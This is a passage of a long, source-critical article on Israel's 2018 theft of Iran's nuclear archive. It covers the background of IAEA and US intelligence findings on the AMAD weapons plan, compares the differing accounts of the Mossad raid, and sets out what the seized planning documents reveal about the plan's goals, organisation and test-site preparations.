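# Israel's 2018 seizure of Iran's nuclear archive and what it revealed about the AMAD plan

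## Iran's nuclear programme and what was believed about it before 2018

Iran's nuclear archive is the collection of records that Iran kept of the AMAD plan, its organised effort to develop nuclear weapons from about 1999 to 2003. In January 2018 Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, took part of the archive from a warehouse in the Shorabad area of Tehran. Israel estimated that it had seized about a fifth of the archive, some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 CDs. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced the seizure on 30 April 2018. Eight days later the United States left the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear activities. Iran denies that it ever ran a nuclear weapons programme.

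Few specialists were surprised to hear of the AMAD plan in 2018, because intelligence agencies and international inspectors had already studied it for more than a decade, using other documents, and had published their conclusions. Judging what the archive added requires knowing those conclusions, and understanding them takes a little physics and treaty law.

### Fissile material and weaponization

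A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atoms split and set off further splitting in a chain reaction. Either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope U-235 can be used. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% U-235. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in fast centrifuges. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to no more than about 5%. Uranium at 20% or above counts as highly enriched, and weapons generally need around 90%.

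By 2011 Iran could enrich uranium to 20%, which it declared as fuel for research reactors. Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% lies in the early stages, and *Iran's Nuclear Ambitions*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes going beyond 20% as less of a technical challenge than getting there. Because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, most of the diplomacy over Iran has concerned enrichment.

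Weaponization is the separate work of turning fissile material into a usable bomb or warhead. In an implosion weapon, the type at issue in Iran, conventional explosives compress a core of fissile material until it can sustain a chain reaction. A state can have a design and even some tested parts but no bomb, because it lacks material for the core or has never shown that the parts work together.

Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a case study for the CIA's centre for intelligence history, argued that the stock of fissile material determines how quickly Iran could get a weapon, and described design as a "well-understood engineering chore". On that view, a warhead drawing is poor evidence that a bomb is near. It can still be good evidence of intent, because much warhead work has no civil use, unlike enrichment.

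### What inspectors can check

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Iran signed in 1968. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, uses safeguards to check that states keep this promise. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors visit to measure it and compare the results with the declarations. Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since May 1974 (IAEA, 2025).

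Under the agreement, inspectors verify that declared material stays in peaceful use and look for nuclear activities that the state has not declared. Undeclared activities are much harder to find with access to declared sites alone. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors access to materials and places beyond the declared ones (IAEA, 2015). Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and resumed applying it in January 2016.

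Safeguards developed around nuclear material, but much weaponization work can be done without any. Engineers can model a warhead on a computer, fire explosives around a substitute metal, or redesign the nose of a missile, and inspectors who measure uranium will not detect it. Evidence of such work has to come from documents, procurement records, satellite images and people who took part. This is the main reason documents, including stolen ones, have mattered so much in the Iranian case.

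The case began in August 2002, when an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors then established that Iran had processed and experimented with undeclared uranium for years. In November 2003 the IAEA reported these failures to declare but, as Treverton recounts, also reported "no evidence" that the hidden work was related to weapons.

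### The "alleged studies" documents

Evidence of that kind reached the IAEA in July 2005, when American officials briefed the agency in Vienna on Iranian computer files that US intelligence had covertly acquired in 2004. Arms Control Wonk's *Bum Dope about Iran's Shahab 3?* (2005) quotes a Wall Street Journal account of tens of thousands of pages in Farsi about work between 2001 and 2003 to adapt the Shahab-3 missile to carry a "black box". Experts at US weapons laboratories thought the box was almost certainly a nuclear warhead.

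The IAEA came to call its own, smaller set of documents the "alleged studies documentation". In the annex to its November 2011 report, the agency put the set at over a thousand pages of correspondence, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, all from one member state (IAEA, 2011). The documents covered three lines of work: the "green salt" project, a process for making a uranium compound outside Iran's declared facilities; tests of high explosives and detonators; and a redesign of the Shahab-3 missile's re-entry vehicle, the section that comes back through the atmosphere, to hold a new payload.

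The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, complained to the New York Times in 2005 that the newspaper's reporters had written of a warhead design when the files described only a re-entry vehicle and never used the word "nuclear". Dawn's *Iran rejects fresh US claim on N-weapons* reported that one US official conceded at the time that the data was not definitive, though "strongly suggestive". Diplomats in Vienna were more sceptical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. CALLS U.S. DATA ON IRAN'S NUCLEAR AIMS UNRELIABLE*.

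So the nuclear reading was an inference, though a fairly strong one. The IAEA consulted experts from states that had not supplied the files and ruled out any other payload that designers might want to burst in the air, such as a chemical one. At a meeting in Tehran in May 2008, Iran agreed that the information, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme, but maintained that it was false and that the papers were forgeries.

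The origin of the files has never been publicly settled. Press stories in 2005 and 2006, based on briefings by US officials, described a laptop stolen from an Iranian engineer. Global Issues' *Iran Laptop Papers Showed the Wrong Missile Warhead* (2010) traces how a different story replaced this one. The newer version appeared in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009). Unnamed intelligence officials had told the institute that German intelligence recruited an Iranian with access to the records, who passed them to his wife shortly before his arrest. She then fled to Turkey and gave the electronic media to US authorities. "Laptop" may only have referred to how Washington shared the data. A German source quoted in Militarist Monitor's *The Vanishing Laptop Scoop* said instead that the files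 came from the MEK, an Iranian exile group, which US officials had denied. All of these accounts rely on anonymous officials, and none provides a chain of custody that outsiders can check.

### The 2007 US intelligence estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint written judgement. In 2005 the agencies assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, and in June 2007 they reached much the same conclusion in a new draft estimate. Analysts then received new intelligence and reviewed all the evidence again, partly to test whether Iran had planted the new information. The final version ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes.

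The key judgments of the 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, which the White House released on 3 December 2007, opened with the "high confidence" finding that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the fall of 2003. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and weaponization, together with covert conversion and enrichment of uranium. The definition excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared as civil, which was continuing although the UN Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend it. The finding was therefore compatible with Iran moving steadily closer to having the material for a bomb. The agencies thought Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one between 2010 and 2015.

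The agencies used "high confidence" to mean that they had good information or that the question allowed a solid judgement, though they could still be wrong. They had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme.

Public reaction focused on the estimate's first clause. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory", and President George W. Bush later wrote that it had weakened support for new sanctions. But on the same page the agencies judged, again with high confidence, that until fall 2003 Iranian military bodies had been "working under government direction to develop nuclear weapons". The United States had therefore said publicly, ten years before the raid in Tehran, that Iran once had a nuclear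 weapons programme.

### The IAEA's annex of November 2011

The IAEA took longer to set out its evidence in full, doing so in the 2011 annex. By then it had supplemented the alleged studies documents with information from more than ten member states, its own research, satellite images, and interviews, including one with a leading figure in the smuggling network that had sold Iran centrifuge technology. It judged the information "overall, credible" because independent sources agreed about the technical content, the people and the dates.

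According to the annex, military nuclear work began in the late 1980s at a Physics Research Centre in Tehran. By the late 1990s or early 2000s it had passed into the AMAD plan, under an official named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whose administrative staff were known as the Orchid Office. Most of the activity took place in 2002 and 2003. Project 111 dealt with fitting a new payload into the missile. The internal IAEA paper that the Institute for Science and International Security had published in 2009 described Project 110 as the effort to produce the contents of the warhead.

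Stein (2014) reviewed much of the same evidence in *Concentric Circles* and argued that the managers had kept these projects separate, so many of the researchers probably did not know what they were contributing to. If he is right, an Iranian scientist who worked on one of these projects could sincerely deny having worked on a bomb.

The annex also described how the AMAD plan ended. Member states told the IAEA that senior Iranian officials issued a "halt order" in late 2003 because they were concerned about the security situation in Iraq and its neighbours. The American agencies had attributed the halt mainly to international pressure after Iran's undeclared work was exposed. According to the annex, staff stayed on to document what each project had achieved, then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces. The IAEA therefore had reports of this documentation more than six years before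 the raid.

The IAEA acknowledged that it had less information about the period after 2003. It reported that some activities had resumed and that some might still be going on. Fakhrizadeh kept his leading role through two successor bodies, and from February 2011 he headed the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND).

A weakness of the annex is that most of its detail about the AMAD plan came from the alleged studies documents, which had a single supplier and an uncertain origin. The other sources tended to corroborate the documents and covered areas the documents did not, but they could not have replaced them.

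### The Final Assessment

In July 2015 Iran and the IAEA agreed a "road-map" to resolve the outstanding questions by the end of the year. Iran sent written explanations in August, the agency replied with questions in September, and technical meetings and site visits followed. The result was the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), dated 2 December. It reached three main conclusions, which The Iran Primer's *IAEA Responds to Israeli Claims* (2018) reproduces in full:

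- Before the end of 2003 Iran carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device "as a coordinated effort", and some activities took place afterwards.
- The work got no further than scientific research and studies of feasibility, though Iran did gain some relevant "technical competences and capabilities" along the way.
- The agency had no credible indications of such activities after 2009.

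The IAEA (2018) restated all three findings, almost word for word, after Netanyahu's announcement. They are the baseline for judging what the archive is said to have changed. The second is the most open to dispute, because "technical competences and capabilities" could cover a good deal of practical work, and people who quote the finding often leave those words out.

The summary drew on twelve separate assessments, which varied widely in strength. The IAEA was fairly firm on nuclear material. It had found no undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had admitted afterwards, and any material available to the AMAD plan would have been small enough to fall within ordinary measurement error. In 2011 its inspectors had found 19.8 kilograms less uranium metal and waste at a Tehran laboratory than the 270.7 kilograms declared, but by 2014 the agency had attributed the difference to such error. It also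 concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers, both before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were "incomplete and fragmented". Inspectors visited two workshops described in the alleged studies documents and found that they matched the descriptions. The agency had learned nothing new since 2011 about preparations for a nuclear test or the warhead's firing system.

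The IAEA had the most difficulty at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. It had information that Iran installed a large steel cylinder there in 2000, suitable for containing explosive experiments. Iran said that the building had only ever stored chemicals for making explosives. When inspectors got environmental samples from the building in September 2015, they found no trace of such chemicals and no cylinder. Since the agency first asked for access, in February 2012, Iran had rebuilt parts of the structure, demolished others nearby and scraped the ground around them. The IAEA judged that this work had "seriously undermined" its ability to carry out verification at the site.

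Iran would not clarify its research on monitored explosions, and it said it could not discuss its explosives modelling because the work was militarily sensitive. The Final Assessment therefore describes what inspectors could establish with partial cooperation, so its finding of "no credible indications" is weaker than a finding that nothing happened.

Iran rejected even this much. In its August submission it denied that a coordinated weapons programme had existed, and specifically that the AMAD plan and the Orchid Office were parts of one. In the discussions that followed, however, it confirmed a significant proportion of the agency's information about the organisations involved. Abbas Araghchi, then deputy foreign minister, told state television that even the finding of "some studies" was incorrect, according to The Jordan Times' *Iran says IAEA nuclear bomb probe now 'closed'*. Iran's formal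 reply, in the IAEA's *Communication du 7 janvier 2016 reçue de la mission permanente* (2016), again called the "alleged studies" documents fakes and insisted that any research on dual-use technology had been for civil or conventional military purposes.

### The nuclear deal and the closed file

The road-map accompanied a larger agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or nuclear deal, which Iran concluded on 14 July 2015 with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear activities in return for relief from sanctions. For fifteen years it was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again. It reaffirmed that it would never seek nuclear weapons, and agreed to avoid activities that could contribute to developing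 a nuclear explosive device. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal six days later.

Iran made clear that it would not carry out the deal while the inquiry into its past stayed open. On 15 December 2015 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, voted unanimously to close its consideration of the matter. The resolution, the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), justifies this on the procedural ground that the two sides had completed the road-map's steps on schedule. The Board made no finding that Iran had answered truthfully or in full. A press report of the vote, preserved by News Sniffer, called the agency's long effort to get full answers "largely unsuccessful".

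Iran and the United States gave different accounts of the IAEA Board's vote to close the file. President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that the IAEA and its Board had admitted that Iran "was not busy making nuclear bombs", which conflicted with the report the Board had just received. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said that the report matched what Washington had long believed, and that attention should now turn to carrying out the deal. Henry Ensher, who spoke for the United States at the meeting, told the Board that closing the file did not reduce the IAEA's authority to pursue new information, "in particular any new concerns regarding weaponization". All three statements appear in The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* (2015).

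## How Israel took the archive, according to those who have described it

According to Israeli accounts, Iran's defence ministry was gathering records of the AMAD plan from around the country in early 2016, within weeks of the Board's vote, and Mossad began working out how to steal them. Almost every detail of what followed comes from Israeli officials, through reporters they chose to brief or through later interviews and books.

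Netanyahu briefly described the operation in a speech on 30 April 2018, and the Israeli Prime Minister's Office published the official text as *PM Netanyahu presents conclusive proof of Iranian secret nuclear weapons program* (2018). The same day, a senior Israeli official gave the New York Times some further details, which Israel Hayom reported in *NYT* (2018). In July, Israel briefed three American reporters and showed them selected documents, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says notion of Mossad raiding Tehran warehouse 'laughably absurd'*. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, who co-wrote the New York Times article that followed, also wrote a much fuller account for Ynet, *Iran's great nuclear deception*. Two other journalists, Yonah Jeremy Bob and Ilan Evyatar, retold the story in *Target Tehran* (2023), as did Yossi Cohen, who ran Mossad from 2016 to 2021, in his memoir, *The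 Sword of Freedom* (2025).

These accounts are not independent, and where two of them agree, both writers may have heard the story from the same man. Bob and Evyatar had extensive access to Cohen, as The Times of Israel's *Israel's (not-so) secret plan to prevent a nuclear Iran* notes. A reviewer for The Cipher Brief found little new in their chapter on the raid and complained that Netanyahu and Cohen "have spun this story for every politician and journalist".

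### Gathering and moving the files

Bergman wrote that after the nuclear deal, Iran collected AMAD records from many sites and private collections into the defence ministry's archive. Officials then worried that inspectors might ask to visit the ministry, so in February 2016 they moved everything to an obscure warehouse in Shorabad, on the southern edge of Tehran, where even the guards did not know what they were protecting. *How Mossad stole Iran's nuclear playbook*, published by Israel Hayom in 2025, reports that Mossad noticed in January 2016 that ministry staff were carrying documents from around the country to a civilian warehouse, and worked out that all of them concerned the nuclear programme.

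Netanyahu, however, said in his speech that Iran had moved the files in 2017. The official who spoke to the New York Times that day said Mossad had identified the warehouse in February 2016 and watched it since. The National's *How Israel infiltrated Iran's nuclear archive in daring blowtorch raid*, which summarised the July briefing, says Israel learned of the building only in 2017. Business Today's summary of *Target Tehran* places the move after Donald Trump's election in November 2016.

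Iran may have moved the files more than once. According to The Jerusalem Post, Cohen writes in his memoir that Mossad brought the raid forward because it learned Iran planned to move them a third time. Bob and Evyatar had already reported that one move forced Mossad to replan the operation from scratch. If the files went to a first hiding place in 2016 and to Shorabad in 2017, both dates could be right, but the official would still have been wrong to say that Mossad had watched the same building since 2016.

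Bergman's explanation, which is an Israeli interpretation of Iran's behaviour, is that Iran moved the archive because it feared inspectors. This fits a move in February 2016, a month after Iran resumed applying the Additional Protocol, better than a move in 2017.

### Two years of preparation

Cohen and his interviewers disagree about who thought of the theft. *When 24 Mossad agents stole proof of Iran's secret nuclear programme*, an extract from Bob and Evyatar's book, describes a January 2016 meeting at which Netanyahu told Cohen that Israel needed to "show the world" that Iran had lied. Cohen claims the idea as his own, according to the Jewish Book Council's *The Sword of Freedom*. Bob and Evyatar write that Netanyahu and Cohen wanted evidence that would undermine the nuclear deal and allow Israel to resume covert operations against Iran, so Mossad looked for incriminating documents.

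Cohen describes agents tracking the people who moved the files, following trucks and shipping containers, intercepting messages, and watching sites from the air and the street. He does not credit any single tip for the discovery of the archive. In an interview with Israel Hayom, *24 agents, 6 hours* (2024), authors Bob and Evyatar also describe an Israeli agent with an engineering degree and fluent Farsi, who repeatedly walked past the warehouse with a male companion, changing her appearance slightly each time.

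Mossad also built a replica of the warehouse abroad for rehearsals, according to *Mossad's Raid in Tehran, 2018*, a Modern War Institute podcast interview with Cohen. Business Today reports that the agents practised cutting open the same model of Iranian-made safe. A looser retelling in Business Standard places the replica in Israel and says Mossad bought the safes from a European manufacturer. According to Cohen's memoir, he wanted to go ahead at once when the time came, but the field commander overruled him and delayed the raid by 24 hours.

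### The night of 31 January 2018

By most accounts, about two dozen people broke in. Bob and Evyatar say they were "most likely" a mix of Israelis and Iranian opponents of the regime, while ProPublica calls them "Israeli-trained operatives". Two guards left the warehouse at about 10 p.m. and were due back at 7 a.m., according to Business Today. Cohen also mentions guard dogs.

Most accounts say the break-in began at 22:31 and give the team six hours and 29 minutes, until 05:00, two hours before the guards were due back. Others say it began at 00:01. Tehran was an hour and a half ahead of Israel that winter, so 22:31 in Mossad's control room near Tel Aviv was 00:01 at the warehouse, and both times may refer to the same moment. Bob and Evyatar do write that Cohen said "Execute" in the control room at 22:31. If they meant Israeli time, the team left the warehouse at 06:30 in Tehran, half an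 hour before the guards were due. But Israel Hayom, drawing on their book, reported that the Iranians discovered the break-in two hours after the team left, which fits only if the times are Tehran time.

At least one scene-setting detail is wrong. According to Business Today's summary of the book, the longest total lunar eclipse of the century darkened the sky that night, but that eclipse took place on 27 July 2018. A shorter one on 31 January ended in the early evening in Tehran, hours before the break-in. The mistake casts little doubt on the raid itself, but it is a reason to treat the story's more dramatic details with caution.

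The agents disabled the alarm and forced open two iron doors. According to Israel Hayom, they then found that someone had rearranged the contents of the warehouse the day before. They consulted headquarters and carried on. Evyatar has also said that the team "knew exactly which safes to cut through", which is hard to reconcile with a last-minute rearrangement unless the safes had stayed where they were.

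There were 32 safes, each 2.7 metres high. Bergman wrote that they stood on heavy, container-like structures with wheels. Business Today describes two shipping containers on flat-bed trailers, with two rows of steel vaults inside. Writers who mention safes and those who mention containers are therefore probably describing the same arrangement, which would have made the archive easy to move again.

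The team did not expect to have time to open all 32 safes. Bergman says the agents opened "less than ten", and Bob and Evyatar say six. The National reports in its opening lines that the team took the contents of all 32, but later says the agents opened only the safes they thought most valuable. Business Standard reports that they opened all 32. Six safes would be 19% of the total, which fits Israel's estimate, cited by Kindler in a post for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that the team took a fifth of the archive. But Israel may have based its estimate on the number of safes opened, in which case the two figures do not corroborate each other.

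The agents cut into the safes with torches that burned at about 3,600°F (2,000°C). According to Bergman, they had come for three kinds of folder: Iran's correspondence with the IAEA, records of site construction and equipment purchases, and above all the design and production of the warhead. They also found unexpected piles of discs, most of them unmarked. They asked the control room what to do and were ordered to take everything.

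Netanyahu said the haul weighed half a ton and included 183 discs. Bergman counted 182 discs and 114 folders, and noted that 8,500 of the pages were handwritten. Israel Hayom's interview mentions "more than one hundred" discs, which is consistent with both counts. Business Standard's figure of 163 looks like a mistake.

### Why Mossad took originals

According to Bergman, in most such operations Mossad agents photograph documents and leave unnoticed. Cohen decided to take the papers themselves because photographing them would have kept the team inside for too long, and because Israel could let outsiders examine the originals, which would help it answer the charge of forgery.

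Arithmetic supports the first reason. To photograph 55,000 pages in six and a half hours, the team would have had to take about 140 pictures a minute, even if opening the safes had taken no time.

The value of the second reason depends on whether Israel later gave specialists access to the originals, because they can test the paper and ink of an original document but not of a scan. Netanyahu showed copies to the public and said that the originals were "in a very safe place". At the July briefing, the American reporters had far less access than a forensic examination requires. They touched some original documents with gloved hands and received copies of others, according to CBN's *Israel Briefs US Reporters on Iranian Nuclear Weaponization*.

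Bob and Evyatar report that before approving the plan, Netanyahu asked Cohen whether Iran had a copy of the archive. If it did not, taking the archive would both expose Iran's technical records and deprive Iran of them, whereas photographing it would only expose them. Cohen replied that he did not know, but that the Iranians might not have made a copy because they were so sure that nobody knew about the archive.

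### The way out

The team left at one minute to five, according to Bergman. Israeli officials did not disclose the route in 2018, and The National could only suggest that the agents had headed for Turkmenistan, Azerbaijan or Iraq. According to later accounts, they went to Azerbaijan. Two trucks carried the material there by separate routes, according to Israel Hayom's interview. Bob and Evyatar write that empty trucks drove elsewhere as decoys. Bergman wrote that about 12,000 Iranian security personnel joined the hunt, while the Modern War Institute puts the number at up to 10,000.

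The accounts differ most on when the archive reached Israel. The official who briefed the New York Times said that the agents had smuggled the original documents there "the same night". Bergman says the material arrived a few weeks later, which is much more plausible because it was half a ton of paper and left Tehran by truck at dawn. Cohen said in a 2021 interview that Mossad had sent much of the material to Tel Aviv electronically before it crossed the border. That might explain how copies arrived early, but the official said that the originals arrived that night.

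Netanyahu said that Israel had obtained the files "a few weeks ago", but the raid had taken place three months earlier. He may have been counting from their arrival in Israel, or he may have been vague on purpose. According to Times of News' *Mossad discovered Iranian nuclear archive in 2016 and smuggled it to Israel* (2018), a blog's copy of a Haaretz report, the official said that Cohen told Trump about the raid in Washington in January. The raid took place on the last night of that month, so either Cohen told Trump in advance or the official had the month wrong.

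Some of these discrepancies are probably ordinary reporting errors. Others may be deliberate, since Mossad had good reason to hide its routes and informants. Either way, outsiders cannot trace the material from the safes to Israel. The Israeli government released photographs of the warehouse and the safes, but these do not show which pages came from which safe, or that every page came from Shorabad. The account of where the material came from depends on Mossad's word, so the case for its authenticity has to rest on other evidence.

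### What Iranian officials have said about a theft

Iran at first denied that there had been a theft. In July 2018 a spokesman for its UN mission said it was "laughably absurd" to think that Iran would leave sensitive information "in some random warehouse in Tehran". Sceptics have used the same argument to suggest forgery. Araghchi, the deputy foreign minister, had called Netanyahu's presentation "a very childish and even a ridiculous play". Khoshnood (2021) quotes a tweet in which Trita Parsi, the former head of the National Iranian American Council, passed on another theory, that it "seems like Mossad raided the IAEA and not Tehran".

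Mohsen Rezaei, a Revolutionary Guard general and secretary of the Expediency Discernment Council, which reports to the supreme leader, seems to have been the first Iranian official to depart from this line in public. In April 2021, days after sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant, he told the Mehr news agency that Iran needed to overhaul its security. One of the failures he listed was that "documents from our entire nuclear [archive] have been stolen", as translated in The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian official admits Israel swiped nuclear archive*. The newspaper supplied the word "archive", and the quoted sentence does not mention Israel or a warehouse. It is still strong evidence that Iran had lost nuclear documents, because a senior general had little reason to invent something so embarrassing.

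President Rouhani made a similar remark in early August 2021, as he was leaving office. Worthy News' *Rouhani confirms Israeli heist of Iran's nuclear archive*, summarising a Times of Israel report based on Iran's Fars news agency, says he spoke of secrets that "the Zionists came and took" from inside the country and showed to Trump, who then abandoned the nuclear deal. JNS's *Rouhani* words the quotation slightly differently, but the meaning is the same. The headline of Iran International's *In Last Speech, Beleaguered Rouhani Admits Israel Stole Nuclear Archive* goes further than either quotation, neither of which contains the word "archive". According to Worthy News, Rouhani also stressed that he was not commenting on whether the documents were authentic, so he conceded that Israel had taken secrets from Iran but did not endorse the papers that Netanyahu had displayed.

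In 2024 the former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that the head of an Iranian intelligence unit responsible for countering Mossad had been an Israeli agent, and that about twenty other double agents had worked with him and helped steal the nuclear documents. If he is right, Mossad had much more inside help than its officials have described. But Ahmadinejad left office in 2013, more than four years before the raid, and may only have been repeating what others had told him.

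## What the planning documents say about the AMAD plan's goals, organisation and timetable

The seized material includes the AMAD plan's presentations, schedules, budgets, organisation charts and minutes of meetings. Israeli officials believe the fifth of the archive they seized gives a reasonably complete picture of the programme, partly because it contains these management records. Israel briefed David Albright, the president of the Institute for Science and International Security, who wrote a series of papers on the archive with co-authors. In January 2019 it also briefed six specialists from Harvard's Belfer Center, who published their conclusions in *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019). Most of what outsiders know about the planning records comes from these two groups, Netanyahu's speech and Bergman.

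### Five warheads of ten kilotons

In his speech, Netanyahu showed a slide from an Iranian presentation and called it the AMAD plan's mission statement. The Israeli Prime Minister's Office gives it in English as "Design, produce and test five warheads, each with ten kiloton TNT yield", for use on a missile. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT. Netanyahu compared the goal to five Hiroshima bombs, which slightly overstates the planned yield, since estimates of the Hiroshima explosion range from 13 to 18 kilotons.

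The slide seems to call for five missile warheads, but a table in an earlier document lists five "explosive systems" and four "warhead systems". Iran Times' *Khatami approved plan to build 5 A-bombs* (2018) reports this in its summary of the Institute for Science and International Security's *The Plan* (2018). The institute thinks "explosive system" meant a basic nuclear device and "warhead system" meant a weapon that a missile could carry. On that reading, Iran wanted four missile warheads, and the fifth device may have been for an underground test.

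In 2007, US intelligence had not said publicly that Iran planned to make a set number of weapons by a set date. Arnold and colleagues list Iran's intent as "unknown" before the archive was seized, when Iran may have wanted only the option to decide later. They treat the production plan as one of the archive's main revelations.

### Projects, managers and ministries

A spreadsheet that Netanyahu displayed divides the AMAD plan into production of yellowcake (the concentrated uranium ore that enrichment starts from), centrifuge enrichment, a warhead project, a project to simulate the weapon on computers, and a test. Netanyahu then listed "five key elements" of a weapons programme as if they were the same five, but his all concern weaponization: weapon design, cores, implosion systems, test preparations and fitting the weapon to a missile. The spreadsheet is broader and shows that Iran managed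 uranium supply and warhead work as parts of one plan.

The project numbering is confusing. Project 110, the warhead effort, also appears as Project 3, and the test site is both Project Midan and Project 3.19. Enrichment is number 2 in one table and 4.4 in later papers. Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019) suggest in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* that clarity was not a priority, since vague labels made the work harder for foreign intelligence to follow.

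An early organisation chart shows Project 110 with four main branches, each with a technical committee. The largest, the "operating system" project, was to develop the implosion device and build the complex for producing it. The other branches covered simulation, the test site, and the warhead's integration into a missile's re-entry vehicle. In 2011 the IAEA had described the missile work as a separate Project 111, so the structure may have changed over time.

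Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the plan's head, signed or received many of the documents. Bergman's article for Ynet describes a letter of 19 January 2001 in which the leader of the team developing the explosive mechanism listed the features it needed to fit the rest of the bomb. Fakhrizadeh wrote his thanks at the bottom and added instructions. If the letter is authentic, he was involved in engineering details as well as administration.

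Arnold and colleagues name the defence industry, the Revolutionary Guards and the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which runs the declared nuclear programme, as participants alongside the defence ministry. A presentation that Bergman saw also lists the intelligence ministry, the Guards' Aerospace Force and their foreign operations branch, the Quds Force. In *The Iranian Nuclear Archive*, Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2019) call Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Aerospace Force when they wrote, "an important player" in the AMAD plan.

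Bergman also describes a Microsoft Project schedule that set out budgets, personnel and experiments. The Tower, a news site, reported that the plans included expected costs, but it did not give the figures. Without them, it is hard to tell whether Iran funded the AMAD plan on the scale its goals required.

### The council that approved the plan

One planning document links the AMAD plan to Iran's most senior politicians. Bergman quotes its heading: "The plan was approved by the Cognitive Sciences and Technologies Council." He explains the council's name as a code for the senior group in charge of the AMAD plan. According to him, its members included:

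- Mohammad Khatami, then president;
- Hassan Rouhani, then secretary of the Supreme National Security Council and president when Israel revealed the archive;
- Ali Shamkhani, then defence minister;
- Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, then head of the Atomic Energy Organization.

Iran Times gives the same four names but calls the body the Supreme Council for Advanced Technologies and says Khatami chaired it. The two titles may be different translations, or one may be a cover name.

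However, Arnold and colleagues point out that the document does not list the council's members. The four names come from separate information about who sat on the council at the time. Even if that information is right, it does not show that all four were present when the council approved the plan, or how much they knew about it. This matters most for Rouhani and Khatami. Iran Times found Khatami's approval surprising because it considered him the president least interested in nuclear weapons.

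The evidence against Shamkhani is stronger. Bergman reports that the archive contains documents with his signature, and Israeli officials told the Harvard team that he received regular briefings on progress. The evidence about the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, is weaker. The Harvard team writes that he was "reportedly informed", while Bergman found no direct instructions from him and supposes that Khamenei kept his name off the project. That may be so, but his signature could also be missing because he left the matter to others.

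The AMAD plan had a budget and drew on several ministries and military bodies. Despite the uncertainty about individuals, this would have been very difficult to arrange without support from the top of the government. Arnold and colleagues conclude that, if the documents are authentic, the theory that the plan was a rogue operation is no longer tenable.

Accounts differ on what the council approved. The Harvard team describes a decision to manufacture weapons and carry out a test. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker write in *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iran planned to prepare for a test but would have needed a further decision to hold one. The difference matters because a test would have revealed the programme to the world, and leaders could approve the preparations while postponing the decision to test.

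### Project Midan, the plan for a test site

Iran called its preparations for an underground test Project Midan, from the Farsi word for "field". *Project Midan* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2019) includes a translation of the minutes of a committee meeting on 22 October 2000, at which seven people discussed how to choose a test site for "the operational system". Albright and his co-authors take this to be the managers' term for the warhead. One participant, Naderi, recommended a site for explosions of up to ten kilotons (equal to 10,000 tons of TNT), the same yield as in the mission statement. A conventional weapon would be unlikely to need such a site.

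Fakhrizadeh missed the meeting. The committee seems to have accepted the proposal, but apparently changed it to put theoretical work first. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, who became head of the Atomic Energy Organization in 2011, probably wrote the proposal. His colleagues recommended choosing a manager for the project, evidently because they thought he had too much to do.

Project Midan began on 12 December 2000, less than two months later. A site-selection report from August 2002 compared regions by population, distance from cities, weather and other factors. The planners picked four areas and then five sites within them, which are the five points on the map Netanyahu showed. They also studied how to measure the strength of a nuclear explosion from its seismic waves and from the radioactive material it leaves. In early 2003 they set off three buried conventional charges to practise the seismic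 method.

The project was due to finish on 16 November 2003. A table that Albright and his co-authors date to about 2002 lists it as 38% complete, against a planned 46%. Much of the completed work was on paper. A slide from about the same time lists the design of the seismic and radiochemical methods as complete, but their implementation as only 30% and 10% complete. A test would also have needed a deep shaft. The institute could not establish that anyone had begun to dig one, and it found no sign of construction in commercial satellite images of the five places.

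### What the 2002 progress table shows

A plan is good evidence of what its managers intended, how they divided the work and what resources they expected to have. It is much weaker evidence that anyone did the work, or did it on time. The 2002 table is unusually useful because it sets actual progress beside planned progress. These are its figures for three parts of the enrichment project, as reported by Albright and colleagues:

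| Part | Planned start | Planned finish | Expected progress | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial model | 3 October 1999 | 18 March 2002 | 91% | 70% |
| Pilot plant | 21 March 2001 | 18 March 2002 | 38% | 4% |
| Main plant | 23 September 2001 | 18 March 2004 | 10% | 0% |

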